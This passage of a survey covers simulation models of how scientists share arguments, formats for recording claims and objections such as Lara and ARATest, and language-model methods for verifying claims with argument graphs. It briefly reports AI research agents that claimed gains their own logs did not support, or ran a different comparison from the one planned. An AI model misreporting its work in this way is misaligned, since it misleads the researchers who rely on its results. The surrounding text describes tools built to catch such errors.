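The version in *Epistemic Effects of Scientific Interaction* used 10,000 runs, which reduces that error to half a percentage point. It had three theories, and the best one could answer every attack on its 85 arguments. Both rivals were clearly worse in an easier setting, but one was nearly as good in a harder setting. Each group had up to five members, who all started on the same theory.

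Borg and colleagues used two criteria for success. The *monist* criterion requires all agents to end on the best theory. The *pluralist* criterion, taken from the first design, suits philosophers who think science benefits when researchers keep pursuing rival theories.

With up to 20 reliable agents, the amount of sharing hardly mattered. With 30 or more, more sharing increased success by both criteria and added very little time. But when agents needed three rounds instead of one to take in information, communities that shared less finished sooner.

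Agents who concealed attacks, now called deceptive, again did clearly worse than reliable agents at the same level of sharing, though they were slightly faster. Communities of about 20 or 30 agents reached consensus on the best theory most often, while larger ones were better at keeping it among the most popular theories. The designers suggest that information circulates less well in large communities because the groups stay small.

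None of these runs showed the advantage Zollman had found for less communication. However, even at the highest level of sharing, agents shared far less than in his complete network, because each met someone from one other group only about once a week and heard only recent news. The 2018 results show that moderate sharing is better than little sharing in this model, but the runs did not include the most connected communities, where Zollman found the most harm.

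Borg and colleagues also report that the search for a defence had hardly any effect on the results. Agents search near the attacked argument, but the defence may be on a distant branch. This weakens the claim that the results come from representing science as argument, because this search is the agents' most argumentative behaviour.

### Cautious switching and the choice of criterion

Borg, Frey and colleagues (2019), in *Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry*, tested networks closer to Zollman's. Each group of five had a representative, and the representatives formed a cycle, a wheel or a complete network. The model again had three theories of 85 arguments, with 10,000 runs for nearly every setting.

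The 2019 version also questioned the scoring rule, because counting defended arguments favours large theories, even if they face many unanswered objections. The table compares this rule with three alternatives, using two theories from the paper. An agent knows three arguments of theory 1, one of which is defended, and six of theory 2, three of which are defended.

| Agents prefer the theory with | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Preferred |
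| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The most defended arguments | 1 | 3 | Theory 2 |
| The fewest undefended arguments | 2 | 3 | Theory 1 |
| The lowest product of undefended and known arguments | 2 × 3 = 6 | 3 × 6 = 18 | Theory 1 |
| The lowest share of undefended arguments | 2/3 | 3/6 | Theory 2 |

The product rule is stricter with a well-developed theory than with a new one that has the same number of problems. This follows Lakatos's view that young research programmes have many anomalies, which scientists expect to resolve over time.

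The choice of rule greatly affected the results. Counting defended arguments gave the worst results in every network, whether the rivals were weak or strong. Using the share of undefended arguments worked very well when the rivals were weak, but when they were strong, the product rule did better in the complete network. The three alternatives made agents change theories more often, so they learned more about each theory before settling on one.

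The researchers then tested cautious switching, in which an agent leaves its theory only if a rival is better by a clear margin in ten evaluations. Caution increased success only in complete networks whose agents counted defended arguments. In all other cases it had no effect or did harm. But the model puts no burden on agents that switch, while a real laboratory may need new equipment and training to change theories. Since agents without the thresholds also switched very often, caution might still help in practice.

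The complete network was both faster and more successful than the others, which is the reverse of Zollman's result for reliability. The reason seems to be that missed information is harder to replace in the argument model. In Zollman's model, each batch of patients provides the same kind of evidence, so an agent who misses one batch can learn as much from the next. In the argument model, an agent may miss the only argument that answers a serious objection, and because agents pass on only recent findings, some groups may never hear of it.

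Transient diversity also did not explain success in general. The researchers measured diversity as the share of rounds in which the agents had not agreed on a theory. When agents counted defended arguments and the rival theories were strong, runs performed best if this share was below 10% or between 70% and 80%. When agents used the share of undefended arguments, performance slowly declined as diversity increased.

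### NormAN: arguments as pieces of evidence

Agents in these models choose which theory to work on, but they have no degree of belief in any claim. *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues, 2023) introduces NormAN, a framework in which agents exchange evidence about a single claim and update their belief in it by Bayes' rule.

NormAN represents the world as a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of variables and the probabilities that connect them. One of its examples concerns whether a patient has lung cancer. The evidence includes whether the patient smokes, has bronchitis or has an abnormal X-ray. A run proceeds as follows:

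1. The program decides whether the claim is true.
2. It draws a value for each piece of evidence, using the probabilities in the network. If the patient has lung cancer and 20% of such patients have bronchitis, there is a 20% chance that this patient has it.
3. In each round, agents may discover a piece of evidence for themselves and send one that they already have to their neighbours.
4. An agent that learns something new recalculates the probability of the claim from all the evidence it has.

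Whether a piece of evidence counts for or against the claim depends on its value. For example, learning that the patient smokes raises the probability of lung cancer, and learning that the patient does not smoke lowers it. Agents recognise evidence they have already received, so they never count it twice. This avoids the problem of Lab A's second paper on the same mice.

All agents in the first version know the correct Bayesian network, so they can disagree only if they have heard different evidence. The user chooses one of three rules for which piece of evidence agents share: a random one, the most recent one (usually), or the one that most strongly supports the agent's current view. Assaad and colleagues call the last of these the *impact* rule.

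### Why groups become more extreme, and why they stay divided

The first case study of Assaad and colleagues concerns an old finding from psychology that, after a discussion, groups often hold a more extreme version of the view they leaned towards at the start. This shift can look like conformity or bias. The simulation used a balanced artificial network, with three possible arguments for the claim and three equally strong ones against it. In most of the 800 runs, the group still moved further in its initial direction.

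This happens because true claims tend to produce more evidence for them than against them. The agents' first few pieces of evidence usually reflect this imbalance, and discussion gives each agent more evidence from the same world. The shift was sharper in larger groups (up to 500 agents) and weaker in sparse networks, where evidence spread more slowly. A group that becomes more confident after talking may therefore be reasoning well. To judge whether it is, an observer needs to know whether members heard new evidence or only more people repeating the old evidence.

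In the second case study, 50 agents in a complete network each started with one piece of evidence. When they shared at random, every agent eventually had all the evidence and held the same belief. Sharing mostly recent evidence had the same result but took longer. Under the impact rule, the agents stopped learning from one another while their beliefs were still scattered, because each kept repeating its strongest argument and weaker evidence never circulated.

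These agents are not trying to mislead anyone, unlike the laboratory in the previous section that hid its null result. They act like a scientist who mentions only the best evidence in a short talk. The deceptive agents in the argument model hid only attacks on their own theory, but in both models, leaving out evidence made agreement harder even though every message was accurate. A shared record should therefore include minor results, even those that people leave out of their talks.

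### What each model counts as an argument

The two models use the word "argument" for different things.

| | Argument trees | NormAN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An argument is | A point in a graph, standing for a hypothesis and the study behind it | A piece of evidence, such as an abnormal X-ray |
| Arguments affect one another through | Attacks and defences | Probabilities |
| An agent decides | Which theory to work on | How probable a claim is |
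| The right answer is | The theory that can answer every attack | The truth value set at the start |

Lab C's analysis of the spoiled stock would appear in the argument trees as an argument from one theory that attacks an argument from another, and it would count as much as any other attack. In NormAN, the state of the stock would be a variable in the network. An agent who learned that the stock had degraded would give less weight to Lab B's result, by an amount that depends on the probabilities.

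Unlike the trees, NormAN can therefore represent how much an objection matters. But because all its agents know the correct network, they would agree at once on what spoiled stock implies and could not argue about whether Lab C's objection was relevant. Much real scientific argument is about such questions. Assaad and colleagues plan to let agents have different networks.

They also criticise the argument trees because nothing outside the model determines the trees' shape or the pattern of attacks, which makes it hard to say how the results apply to real disputes. The objection is fair, although the networks in their own case studies were stylised too. NormAN's advantage is that researchers can estimate a Bayesian network from real data, while they have no equally established way to measure the attacks in a whole field.

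### Newer models from 2025 and 2026

*Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (2025) reduces the community to two debaters who start with random positions on several propositions. At each step, the program picks one debater to make an argument that their strategy allows. Strategies are judged by the average share of propositions the two debaters are right about, so a debater who is right about three of four scores 0.75. A debate can end in deadlock, where several positions are still possible but neither debater has another valid argument.

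*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) examines influence through imitation rather than argument. Its agents sometimes copy the whole research strategy of their most successful neighbour when doing so would improve their results. They receive no reasons for the strategy, so they have no argument to question.

In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) distinguish between scientists telling each other what a theory predicts and telling each other how strongly the evidence favours it over its rivals. Their *pluralist* agents keep beliefs about both, while a *monist* agent has a single set of estimates, which it adjusts as evidence arrives.

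The agents choose between two simplified theories of burning. According to the phlogiston theory, burning releases a substance, so a burned solid should lose mass. According to the oxygen theory, the solid takes up oxygen and should gain mass. After each observation, an agent increases its support for whichever theory predicted it better.

In one experiment, eight agents measured gas uptake and eight measured changes in mass, in a world that fitted the oxygen theory. When they shared only predictions, the mass group favoured oxygen and the gas group favoured phlogiston. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen.

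In another simulation, 24 agents first saw evidence for phlogiston. After 80 rounds the evidence changed to favour oxygen, but only four agents could see this clearly. The other 20 became almost certain of the oxygen theory when agents shared their support for the theories. Without this sharing, they did not become that certain in the remaining 520 rounds. They moved towards the oxygen theory more slowly when agents shared only predictions than when agents shared nothing. This is probably because the predictions they received helped them adjust the phlogiston theory to fit the new data, so it no longer seemed to fail.

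Hallgren and colleagues conclude that models of science need pluralist agents. The agents in the argument trees partly meet this requirement because they track and compare several theories, though they share only their arguments and not their overall scores. The experiments also show that uninformed agents can benefit from hearing a verdict without the evidence for it, provided the informed agents are right. If the four informed agents had faulty balances, their mistake would presumably spread in the same way.

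The theories in this model are fixed, and agents neither choose their experiments nor report selectively. Evidence keeps arriving whatever they believe, so the model does not address Zollman's original problem, that a community can lose a good theory by ceasing to test it.

### Replication in the models

None of the argument-based models represents replication explicitly. In the argument trees, the attacks are fixed. A second agent that explores an argument may find an attack that the first one missed, but it cannot show that an attack was spurious. In NormAN, each piece of evidence has one value, so every agent that looks for it finds the same thing. A direct repetition of Lab A's experiment could not fail in either model. A programmer could add the replication to NormAN as a separate piece of evidence with its own chance of error.

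Zollman's agents repeat experiments on the new treatment, and their results vary by chance. They add each result to the total without checking whether it contradicts an earlier one or looking for an explanation, so none of the four interpretations of a failed replication in the earlier section could arise.

*Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework* (2018) comes from outside this tradition and does include scientists whose job is to replicate. It simulates a population searching for the statistical model that generated its data. The population also includes mavericks, scientists who test theories, and scientists who check whether a relationship holds under other conditions. In runs without replicators, the strategy of checking other conditions did surprisingly badly, and a mixture of strategies protected the population against relying on a poor one. These scientists propose and compare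 statistical models but do not attack one another's arguments.

A model that combined the two approaches would need experiments that can give wrong results and agents that can argue about why two results differ. Researchers could then use it to test whether a community does better by repeating experiments closely or by changing the methods.

### What idealised models can establish

Zollman presents his medical example as a situation that some scientists face, not as a description of all science. Read this way, his result is a counterexample to the claim that more information always makes a community more reliable. It does not show how often real communities are in this situation.

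Rosenstock and colleagues argue that a simulation result should guide advice about real communities only if it holds when the model's parameters change, and that the result favoring less communication does not. Simulations with argument trees test that result further by changing the model's structure as well as its parameters. Sparse networks did not do better in these simulations, so they do not strengthen the case for limiting communication.

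Borg and colleagues, who designed the argument trees, are cautious about their own results. In their first paper, they call their work a "bookshelf model", meaning that it is still too simple to be fully informative about real science. In the second, they say that its main uses are to test whether earlier findings hold under different assumptions and to help build better models. They respond to the apparent conflict with Zollman by suggesting that each model may fit a different kind of research.

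This reply is reasonable, but it makes the choice of model important. Zollman's model seems closer to a comparison of two treatments by repeated trials, while the argument trees seem closer to a dispute such as the one over peptic ulcers, which Borg and colleagues mention. Researchers abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers in the middle of the twentieth century and revived it in the 1980s. Simulating that case would require estimates of how long each study took, how hard it was to change theories and which objections people knew about at the time. The 2019 paper calls for this kind of calibration, since the benefit of cautious switching depends on how hard it is to switch.

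## Machine-readable records of claims and challenges

In the simulations, the programmer gave every argument a fixed place in a tree or a network, so it was always clear which argument an attack targeted. Laboratories publish prose, so readers must work out which part of an argument a new result supports or challenges. For about twenty years, researchers have designed file formats to record these connections explicitly. AI agents that do research have made the problem more urgent, because they produce claims faster than people can check them.

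### What another agent needs in order to object

Lab B's claim needs an *identifier* that always refers to the same wording, so that Lab C can specify what it is challenging. If Lab B could change "K has no effect" to "K had no effect in our mice" without notice, Lab C's objection would seem to attack something nobody had said. The record also has to link the claim to its *evidence*, and the evidence to its source, such as a row in a data file. It has to state the *inference* too; otherwise Lab C could dispute only the measurements or the conclusion, not the step between them. Each *objection* needs a type and a target, so that a program can determine which part of the argument it affects.

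Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, give the example of an AI agent that credits a new method with a gain of 4.2 percentage points in accuracy, although its own log records a smaller gain or none. Ordinary logging software records every call to the language model, and the false sentence may be in any of them. Yin and colleagues propose giving the claim its own entry, linked to the exact row and value it relies on. A checking program then adds an entry that marks the claim as unsupported and gives both the claimed and the logged figure. The original claim stays in the log so that later readers can see what went wrong.

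### Three earlier formats

Argumentation researchers began the *Argument Interchange Format* at a meeting in Budapest in 2005, so that their programs could exchange arguments. It represents statements as nodes and connects them through other nodes that mark inference, conflict or preference. Lab C's objection would be a conflict node pointing at Lab B's inference. Researchers later built a shared database of arguments on the format. Its users have mainly been people who study arguments or write software for them, not laboratories reporting results.

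A *nanopublication* contains one small formal statement, a record of where the statement came from, and details of who published it. Kuhn, Meroño-Peñuela and colleagues (2018), in *Nanopublications*, give the example of a statement that a woodpecker ate a bark beetle in a conifer wood in 1962. Its source is a study reported in 1985, and a program created the entry from a database dated 2017. The entry's web address includes a code computed from its entire content, so anyone can detect even a tiny change.

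There are millions of nanopublications, but few seem to be scientists' own reports of new findings. Kuhn and colleagues counted 10.8 million in 2018. Programs had converted most of these from life-science databases, and the total included multiple releases of the same database, such as 21 of one on biological pathways. According to Nanopub Registry's *How many nanopublications have been published?* (2026), the older network now holds around 11 million, mostly unsigned, and the current registry tracks about 80,000 signed ones.

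To write a nanopublication, somebody has to translate the finding into a formal vocabulary. *Broadening the Scope of Nanopublications* (2013) called this unrealistic in many cases and proposed allowing English sentences instead. *Micropublications* objected that a nanopublication leaves out the evidence. That is acceptable for a settled fact, such as that mosquitoes transmit malaria, but a claim without evidence would not have helped the nineteenth-century scientists still investigating the question. Nanopublications can also contain other content, such as reviews, as *Nanopublication-Based Semantic Publishing and Reviewing* (2022) points out. Kuhn (2026), in *Knowledge Pixels April 2026 Updates*, announced that the foundation NLnet had accepted a project called Nanoarguments, with details to follow.

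A *micropublication* can contain the whole argument. Its entries may be statements, data or methods, and each can support or challenge another. A challenge is direct if it targets the claim and indirect if it targets something that supports the claim. Readers could follow these links to trace a chain of citations back to data. *Micropublications* cites a study of over 300 publications on one neuromuscular disorder, in which reviews in reputable journals stated claims with no supporting evidence as facts. But the paper illustrates its model with examples from Alzheimer's research and does not report any wider use. It also says that authors might not adopt such a format because they have an incentive to publish their claims but little incentive to formalise them.

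None of these formats includes a rule for deciding which claims stand.

### How Lara checks a claim

Yifeng He and Jiachen Liu built such a rule into Lara, the language they describe in *Beyond Natural Language*. A Lara file contains four kinds of entry:

- *Claims*, each of which pairs an English sentence with a formal statement.
- *Evidence*, where each entry has a formal statement, a source and a label for its origin. The label also says whether someone observed the evidence, attested to it, assumed it or certified it.
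- *Arguments*, which apply a named inference scheme to the evidence.
- *Attacks*, each aimed at a particular part of an argument.

Authors take inference schemes from a separate *policy* that they cannot change, so they cannot invent an easy scheme for their own claim. The policy also determines which evidence to admit based on its kind and origin, so a community could exclude an anonymous remark about a broken freezer.

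Each scheme has critical questions, some of them mandatory. In the example policy, the questions for controlled experiments are whether the experimenters assigned subjects at random, whether the sample was large enough, and whether the effect holds under other conditions. Authors must answer each mandatory question with evidence. If they leave one unanswered, the checker rejects the file and names the question. Lab A's argument stood in ASPIC+ without any record of how the lab assigned its mice, but the lab would need that record here.

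An attack can rebut, undermine or undercut an argument, and the policy limits all three. To undercut an argument, for example, an agent has to establish an exception that the policy lists for that argument's scheme. The checker also verifies that the file includes attacks between any two complete arguments whose conclusions the policy treats as contradictory and whose final steps are open to dispute.

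The checker then translates the file into a Dung framework, in which every complete argument is a node. As in ASPIC+, an attack on one part also counts against every argument that contains that part. The grounded rule determines which arguments to accept, and each claim receives one of four statuses.

| Status | Condition |
| --- | --- |
| Gap | Nobody has entered a complete argument for the claim |
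| Justified | The rule accepts at least one argument for the claim |
| Contested | The rule accepts none, but leaves at least one undecided |
| Defeated | The rule rejects every argument for the claim |

Dung's framework has no equivalent of a gap, because its graph contains only arguments that somebody has already made. Authors can use the distinction between a gap and a defeat to see whether they need to supply a missing argument or answer an objection.

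### When a failed experiment counts

The main example in *Beyond Natural Language* is a computing method, M, with an accuracy of 0.74, compared with 0.71 for an older method. The file contains the claims that M improves accuracy on a certain distribution of data, D, and that 0.71 is less than 0.74. The researchers' notes also record a failed experiment in which the improvement vanished under a *distribution shift*, a change in the kind of data.

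The first version of the file contains no evidence that the effect holds outside D, so it cannot include the argument for the improvement. The improvement claim therefore has the status "gap". The arithmetic claim is justified because a separate program has confirmed the comparison.

The second version adds a result from other data that answers the open question and completes the argument. It also uses the failed experiment to undercut that argument, since the policy lists a distribution shift as an exception to the scheme. The undercut is unanswered, so the claim of improvement is defeated. The arithmetic claim is still justified, because the undercut applies only to the inference from the measured effect to the improvement.

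This verdict seems harsh, because the claim was only about D, and a failure on other data is not an obvious reason to doubt an improvement on D. The policy still requires evidence from outside D, which He and Liu acknowledge is a choice. Without that question and that exception, the same measurements would have justified the claim.

The first version already included the failed experiment, where it had no effect. He and Liu proved that adding a piece of evidence never changes the status of any claim, because an evidence entry does not specify what it counts for or against. The failed experiment might have exposed a flaw in the original comparison or concerned a different population. Somebody has to decide which, and enter an argument or an attack that uses the experiment.

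This way, the checker does not have to interpret results. However, an unfavorable result can remain in the file indefinitely without affecting the verdict if nobody records it as an attack.

If a community sets aside a doubtful measurement, it may also remove an argument that was defeating a claim. The claim would then become justified only because that argument was missing. To prevent this, Lara labels a claim "evidence-blocked" if its status might depend on the removed material.

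### Using an argument in another setting

Suppose a reviewer copies Lab A's argument into a file that also contains an objection based on the lab's cage records. The argument is still complete, because the copy includes all its premises and answers. But Lab A's own file did not contain the objection, so a claim that was justified in that file may be defeated in the reviewer's.

He and Liu proved a general version of this. An argument carries over if the new setting admits the same evidence and has the same rules, allowing for differences in vocabulary. The verdict is guaranteed to carry over only if the arguments and attacks in the two files also correspond, which a program can check. A researcher can also check several files to see whether a claim is justified in at least one of them or in all of them.

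Sometimes an argument that works in one setting does not work in another. In one demonstration, a deduction assumes the parallel postulate of geometry. In a setting without the postulate, the claim has a gap in its support, although nobody has refuted it.

Including the setting in a claim also helps to separate real disagreements from apparent ones. He and Liu encoded pairs of opposite findings about *pruning*, which removes parts of an AI model to make it smaller. Paired findings about the same test were both contested, while those about different tests did not attack each other and were both justified. In the second case, the file also recorded that comparing the methods would require running both in the same setting. If Lab A had used young mice and Lab B old ones, a record like this would suggest running both experiments on mice of the same age.

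### Testing the checker and 60 encoded claims

Most of the proofs about Lara are machine-checked, in about 117,000 lines of the proof language Lean. The working checker, a separate program, agreed with the Lean version on all 673 test files that called for a verdict and all 66 malformed ones. To test individual checks, He and Liu switched them off and reran 655 files. Without the mandatory questions, the program accepted 18 files with incomplete arguments. Without the search for missing attacks, it accepted five files with a missing attack, and when they also stopped checking the types of attacks, it accepted 32 more. The faults were planted, so these results show that the checks work but don't measure how often authors would make such mistakes.

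They also wrote an imaginary review of a real paper on APT, a pruning method. The table shows how the status of three claims changes.

| Claim about APT | As submitted | After the reviews | After the authors' reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its benchmark result against the unpruned model | Justified | Defeated | Justified |
| One component is critical | Gap | Gap | Justified |
| Training needs little memory | Justified | Defeated | Defeated |

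The reviewers challenge the benchmark claim with an objection to the test protocol and a conflicting replication, and the authors defeat both challenges. The authors also supply missing evidence about variation between runs, which lets them add an argument about the component. They do not answer the objection about memory, so the claim it challenges remains defeated.

Real records contained far fewer objections. He and Liu sampled 60 claims from 27 research records, some derived from papers and some produced by AI agents, and had an AI model annotate them. Under the chosen policy, 48 claims had gaps, nine were justified, three were defeated and none was contested. Of the 176 mandatory questions about the claims, 71 had no satisfactory answer.

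Only three valid attacks turned up, all undercuts. The annotator also classified 194 dead ends, most of them options the researchers had considered and rejected. Only one dead end became an attack that defeated a claim.

He and Liu caution that the sample cannot show why there were so few attacks. The original records may have omitted objections, the annotator may have missed them, or Lara may have been unable to express them. Likewise, the 48 gaps are in the encoded files and do not prove that the original research lacked support. Human review of the annotations was still pending. Attacks may also have been rare because objections usually appear in other people's papers and in reviews, while each of these records covered a single project.

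The checker took less than a thousandth of a second on a typical file from this study. But none of the resulting graphs had more than two arguments and one attack, so this is only weak evidence of how fast it would run on the claims of a whole scientific field.

### Research packages and executable tests

Many of the 60 claims came from *agent-native research artifacts*. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) proposes these packages to give AI agents what they need to understand and repeat a project. Each package contains the claims and reasoning, the code, the raw results, and a history of the project that includes failed experiments and abandoned ideas. An agent trying to reproduce a result can receive the package without the raw results, so it cannot copy the expected numbers.

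In tests on two sets of research tasks, agents answered 72.4% of questions correctly without these packages and 93.7% with them, and their success at reproducing experiments rose from 57.4% to 64.4%. Records of earlier failures sped up work on open-ended tasks, but they could also keep a capable agent from trying something new. The main benefit for a critic is seeing failures that a paper would have left out. The packages don't record which claims those failures count against, so Lara adds that information.

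*From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, 2026) introduces ARATest, which turns a claim into a test that a program can run. A declaration specifies which quantities to compare, in which cases, and how to treat rounding. The possible verdicts are that the claim holds, that the evidence violates it, or that the result is inconclusive. If the evidence violates the claim, ARATest reports the numbers responsible so that a critic can repeat the check.

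The cases a claim covers matter as much as the comparison it makes. One paper claims that, on four named image datasets, a new measure predicts accuracy better than the usual one. On a fifth dataset, the usual measure does better, with a correlation of 0.980 against 0.582. ARATest does not count this result against the claim, because the claim excludes that dataset.

He and colleagues tried to declare 243 claims from 33 packages and obtained faithful, usable tests for 54. Of these 54 claims, 32 held, eight were violated and 14 were inconclusive. Two of the violations revealed errors in published papers, which the papers' authors confirmed. One was in the APT paper, which reports that APT trains 8.4 times as fast as a rival on one model, but the times in its table give a factor of 8.66.

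ARATest found all 553 errors planted in data tables and raised no false alarms on 19 correct cases, while two language-model judges found 342 and 319 of the errors. The judges received the same explicit version of each claim, so the experiment tested how accurately they checked the claims, not how well the claims had been translated from prose.

ARATest can also have an AI agent run new experiments with a paper's code. He and colleagues treat a failed run as a reason to investigate further, because the agent may have changed a metric or skipped a control. This precaution makes sense for shared records in general. A critic could use a violation in the reported data to attack a claim directly, but before using a failed new run, they would have to argue that it was a fair test.

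### Keeping the evidence and the claim at the same version

A claim can lose its support when someone edits it. *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (Tiltack, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a person approves one version of a claim and somebody then changes its meaning, while the evidence and the approval still refer to the old version. Every document in the record may be genuine, but together they make the new claim look better supported than it is.

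The proposed PAC-2026 protocol allows publication only if the same exact version passes six checks. These cover the evidence, the analysis and its outputs, the disclosure of measurements, human approval, what readers will see, and later changes such as corrections. A strong result on one check cannot make up for failing another, and a check that nobody can complete counts as a failure.

Tiltack and colleagues call a claim "independently challengeable" if an outsider can reconstruct and dispute its basis and later status without unrecorded help from the people who published it. A claim that meets this standard may still be false. In computer models of the protocol, 76 deliberately unsafe arrangements all produced the expected failure. No outside team has yet built the protocol from its specification alone, and nobody has tested it in real publishing.

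The approaches could work together because they settle different questions.

| Record | What it gives a critic | What a program can decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nanopublication | The exact claim and its source | Whether anyone has altered the entry |
| Agent-native research artifact | Claims, code, results and failed attempts | Whether the package is well formed and its results can be reproduced |
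| Lara | Premises, inference steps and attacks | Whether the claim survives the recorded attacks |
| ARATest | The exact comparison and cases | Whether the numbers agree with the claim |
| PAC-2026 | The versions of the evidence, approval and text | Whether this version may be published |

### The gap between the sentence and the formula

Lara never checks that a claim's formal statement means the same as its English sentence. A person signs the link between them, and the checker uses only the formal statement. Someone could pair the sentence "K cures cancer" with a formula meaning that K slowed tumour growth in one group of mice, and the checker might report the claim as justified. Lara can automatically copy numbers from the evidence into the sentence, which prevents some misquotations but not exaggerated conclusions.

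The same gap can hide a disagreement. If Lab A's formula refers to "mice" and Lab B's refers to "laboratory mice", the checker may treat these as different settings even if both labs meant the same animals. It would then find no conflict, and both claims could be justified.

The checker also cannot tell whether the data are sound. If Lab A invented its measurements and labelled them as observed, its argument could pass every test. A policy can exclude evidence of doubtful origin, but the author is the one who labels the origin. Other agents would have to obtain evidence of the fraud and enter it as an attack.

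The ARATest study suggests that translation errors are common. With an early, smaller set of test types, an AI agent produced 24 declarations, and a reviewer accepted only 18 as faithful. Five of the other six had changed the claim, for example by replacing a stated ratio with "greater than". The reviewer was also an AI model, so it may have missed other errors. Of the eight violations that He and colleagues found with the full version, four came from mistakes in the research package, not the paper. In another case, the program that built the package swapped two column headings, which made a correct claim seem to contradict its own table.

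A claim can also fail to match the experiment behind it. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AI research runs in which the plan was to add to a model, but the agent wrote code that replaced the model instead. The resulting score was real, but it came from a different comparison than the one planned.

Wang and colleagues audited their own system, XCientist, and three others by checking claims against their sources, code and experiments. Their counts for the other three systems add up to 344 checks, some of which may involve the same claim. Of these, 14 found a confirmed mismatch and 172 could not be settled because the records were inadequate. XCientist keeps more detailed records, and of its 362 checks, three found a mismatch and 26 could not be settled. The team designed both the audit and the system that did best in it, but the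 pattern suggests that missing records are a bigger problem than proven errors when checking such claims.

A community could let agents challenge whether a formula matches its sentence, although better records would not guarantee the match. It could treat "this formula expresses this sentence" as an ordinary premise of the argument and require evidence for it, such as a review by someone outside the project. An agent that found the translation too generous could then undermine that premise, and the claim would lose its status until somebody answered the objection or corrected the formula.

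## Language models that build support and attack graphs

Recording arguments in a format such as Lara takes a lot of work, so researchers have begun to give the job to language models. One approach is to extract arguments from existing text. *ARGUS* (Caputo, Greco and La Cava, 2026) presents a tool in which a language model splits a text into arguments and finds the attacks and supports between them, and a solver then computes which arguments to accept. In the other approach, the model receives only a claim and writes the arguments itself. Most of the experiments so far test the second approach.

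### How an ArgLLM reaches a verdict

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, call their method an *argumentative large language model*, or ArgLLM. It judges a claim in four steps:

1. The model writes one short argument for the claim and one against it, or declines if it has no convincing argument. In a deeper version, it then does the same for each of those two arguments.
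2. The model gives each argument a base score, based on whether the argument is true and how well it supports or attacks its target. The claim starts either at a neutral 0.5 or at the model's own confidence in it.
3. DF-QuAD, the rule described earlier, computes the claim's final strength.
4. The verdict is "true" if the final strength is above 0.5, and "false" otherwise.

One of their examples is the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The supporting argument, that the works were once controversial, scores 0.85, and the attacking argument, about a lack of precise historical records, scores 0.70. The claim's final strength is 0.75. If it had started at 0.5, these two arguments would have raised it only to 0.575. The result fits a starting score of about 0.7, so most of the claim's strength probably came from the model's initial score.

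The experiments show the same pattern. Freedman and colleagues used three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim covers facts that take several steps to work out, and MedClaim comes from medical exams. They compared ArgLLMs with asking a model directly and with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before answering. The table shows accuracy for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and for the larger GPT-4o on the one set where they tested it.

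| Claims and model | Direct question | Chain of thought | Graph, claim starts at 0.5 | Graph, model scores the claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulClaim, GPT-4o mini | 78% | 79% | 74% | 81% |
| StrategyClaim, GPT-4o mini | 77% | 75% | 66% | 74% |
| MedClaim, GPT-4o mini | 74% | 72% | 62% | 71% |
| MedClaim, GPT-4o | 85% | 85% | 74% | 83% |

When the arguments alone determined the verdict, accuracy was 4 to 12 points lower than with a direct question. Letting the model score the claim recovered most of this loss. Freedman and colleagues present the method's main benefit as a verdict that people can inspect and dispute, with little or no loss of accuracy. This is a fair summary of the last column, but the recovered accuracy comes from the model's score for the claim, which is the only number in the graph that no argument explains.

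### Merging the arguments of several models

*MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) combines argument trees from three small open models, Llama, Mistral and Phi. Each model writes up to three arguments about the claim and chooses whether each supports or attacks it. In the deeper version, each model then adds up to three arguments about each of its initial arguments.

The program can either keep every argument from all three trees, which Ng and colleagues call *simple union*, or merge similar ones. To merge them, it uses a small language model to convert each argument into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then compares lists from different trees by their cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when two texts mean nearly the same thing, and merges arguments whose similarity exceeds a threshold.

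GPT-4o mini then scores the arguments, none of which it wrote, for relevance, factuality and ambiguity. It chooses from seven labels between "certain" and "uncertain", and the program converts these labels to numbers. The claim's starting score is either 0.5 or a rating from GPT-4o mini. DF-QuAD calculates the claim's final score, which is compared with a threshold of 0.5 to give the verdict. The table gives the accuracy of the one-layer version on the same three types of claim.

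| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best of the three small models | 71.0% | 65.2% | 60.2% |
| Majority vote of the three | 72.4% | 64.2% | 57.0% |
| MArgE, claim starts at 0.5 | 71.5% | 69.5% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 80.2% | 79.4% | 76.0% |
| Three separate graphs and a vote, GPT-4o mini rates the claim | 82.3% | 78.2% | 68.2% |
| MArgE, GPT-4o mini rates the claim | 83.7% | 79.7% | 71.5% |

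Merging the trees worked better than evaluating them separately and taking a vote. But the largest improvement, about 13 points on average, came from having GPT-4o mini rate the claim. On medical claims, MArgE did worse than GPT-4o mini alone, even with a second layer of arguments (73.3%). Ng and colleagues suggest that the small models knew too little medicine, so their arguments apparently made GPT-4o mini less accurate.

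Merging similar arguments lowered accuracy by about 0.8 points compared with simple union. This is a little surprising, because repeated arguments inflate a claim's strength, as happened in Lab A's second paper. The matching may have merged arguments that differed in an important detail, or an argument that several models produce may be slightly more likely to be good.

Gorur, Rago and Toni apply a related idea to forecasting. Several agents, which may disagree, each bring a graph of evidence for and against a prediction.

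### Graphs compared with free debate

Ng and colleagues also compared MArgE with unstructured debate. In the debate, two of the small models argued for three rounds, one defending the correct answer and the other opposing it. GPT-4o mini then read the transcript and decided. MArgE used the same pairs of models, and GPT-4o mini rated the claim and the arguments.

MArgE with two layers of arguments was more accurate than every version of the debate on StrategyClaim and MedClaim. On TruthfulClaim, the best version of the debate was more accurate for all three pairs, by 0.2 to 2.6 points.

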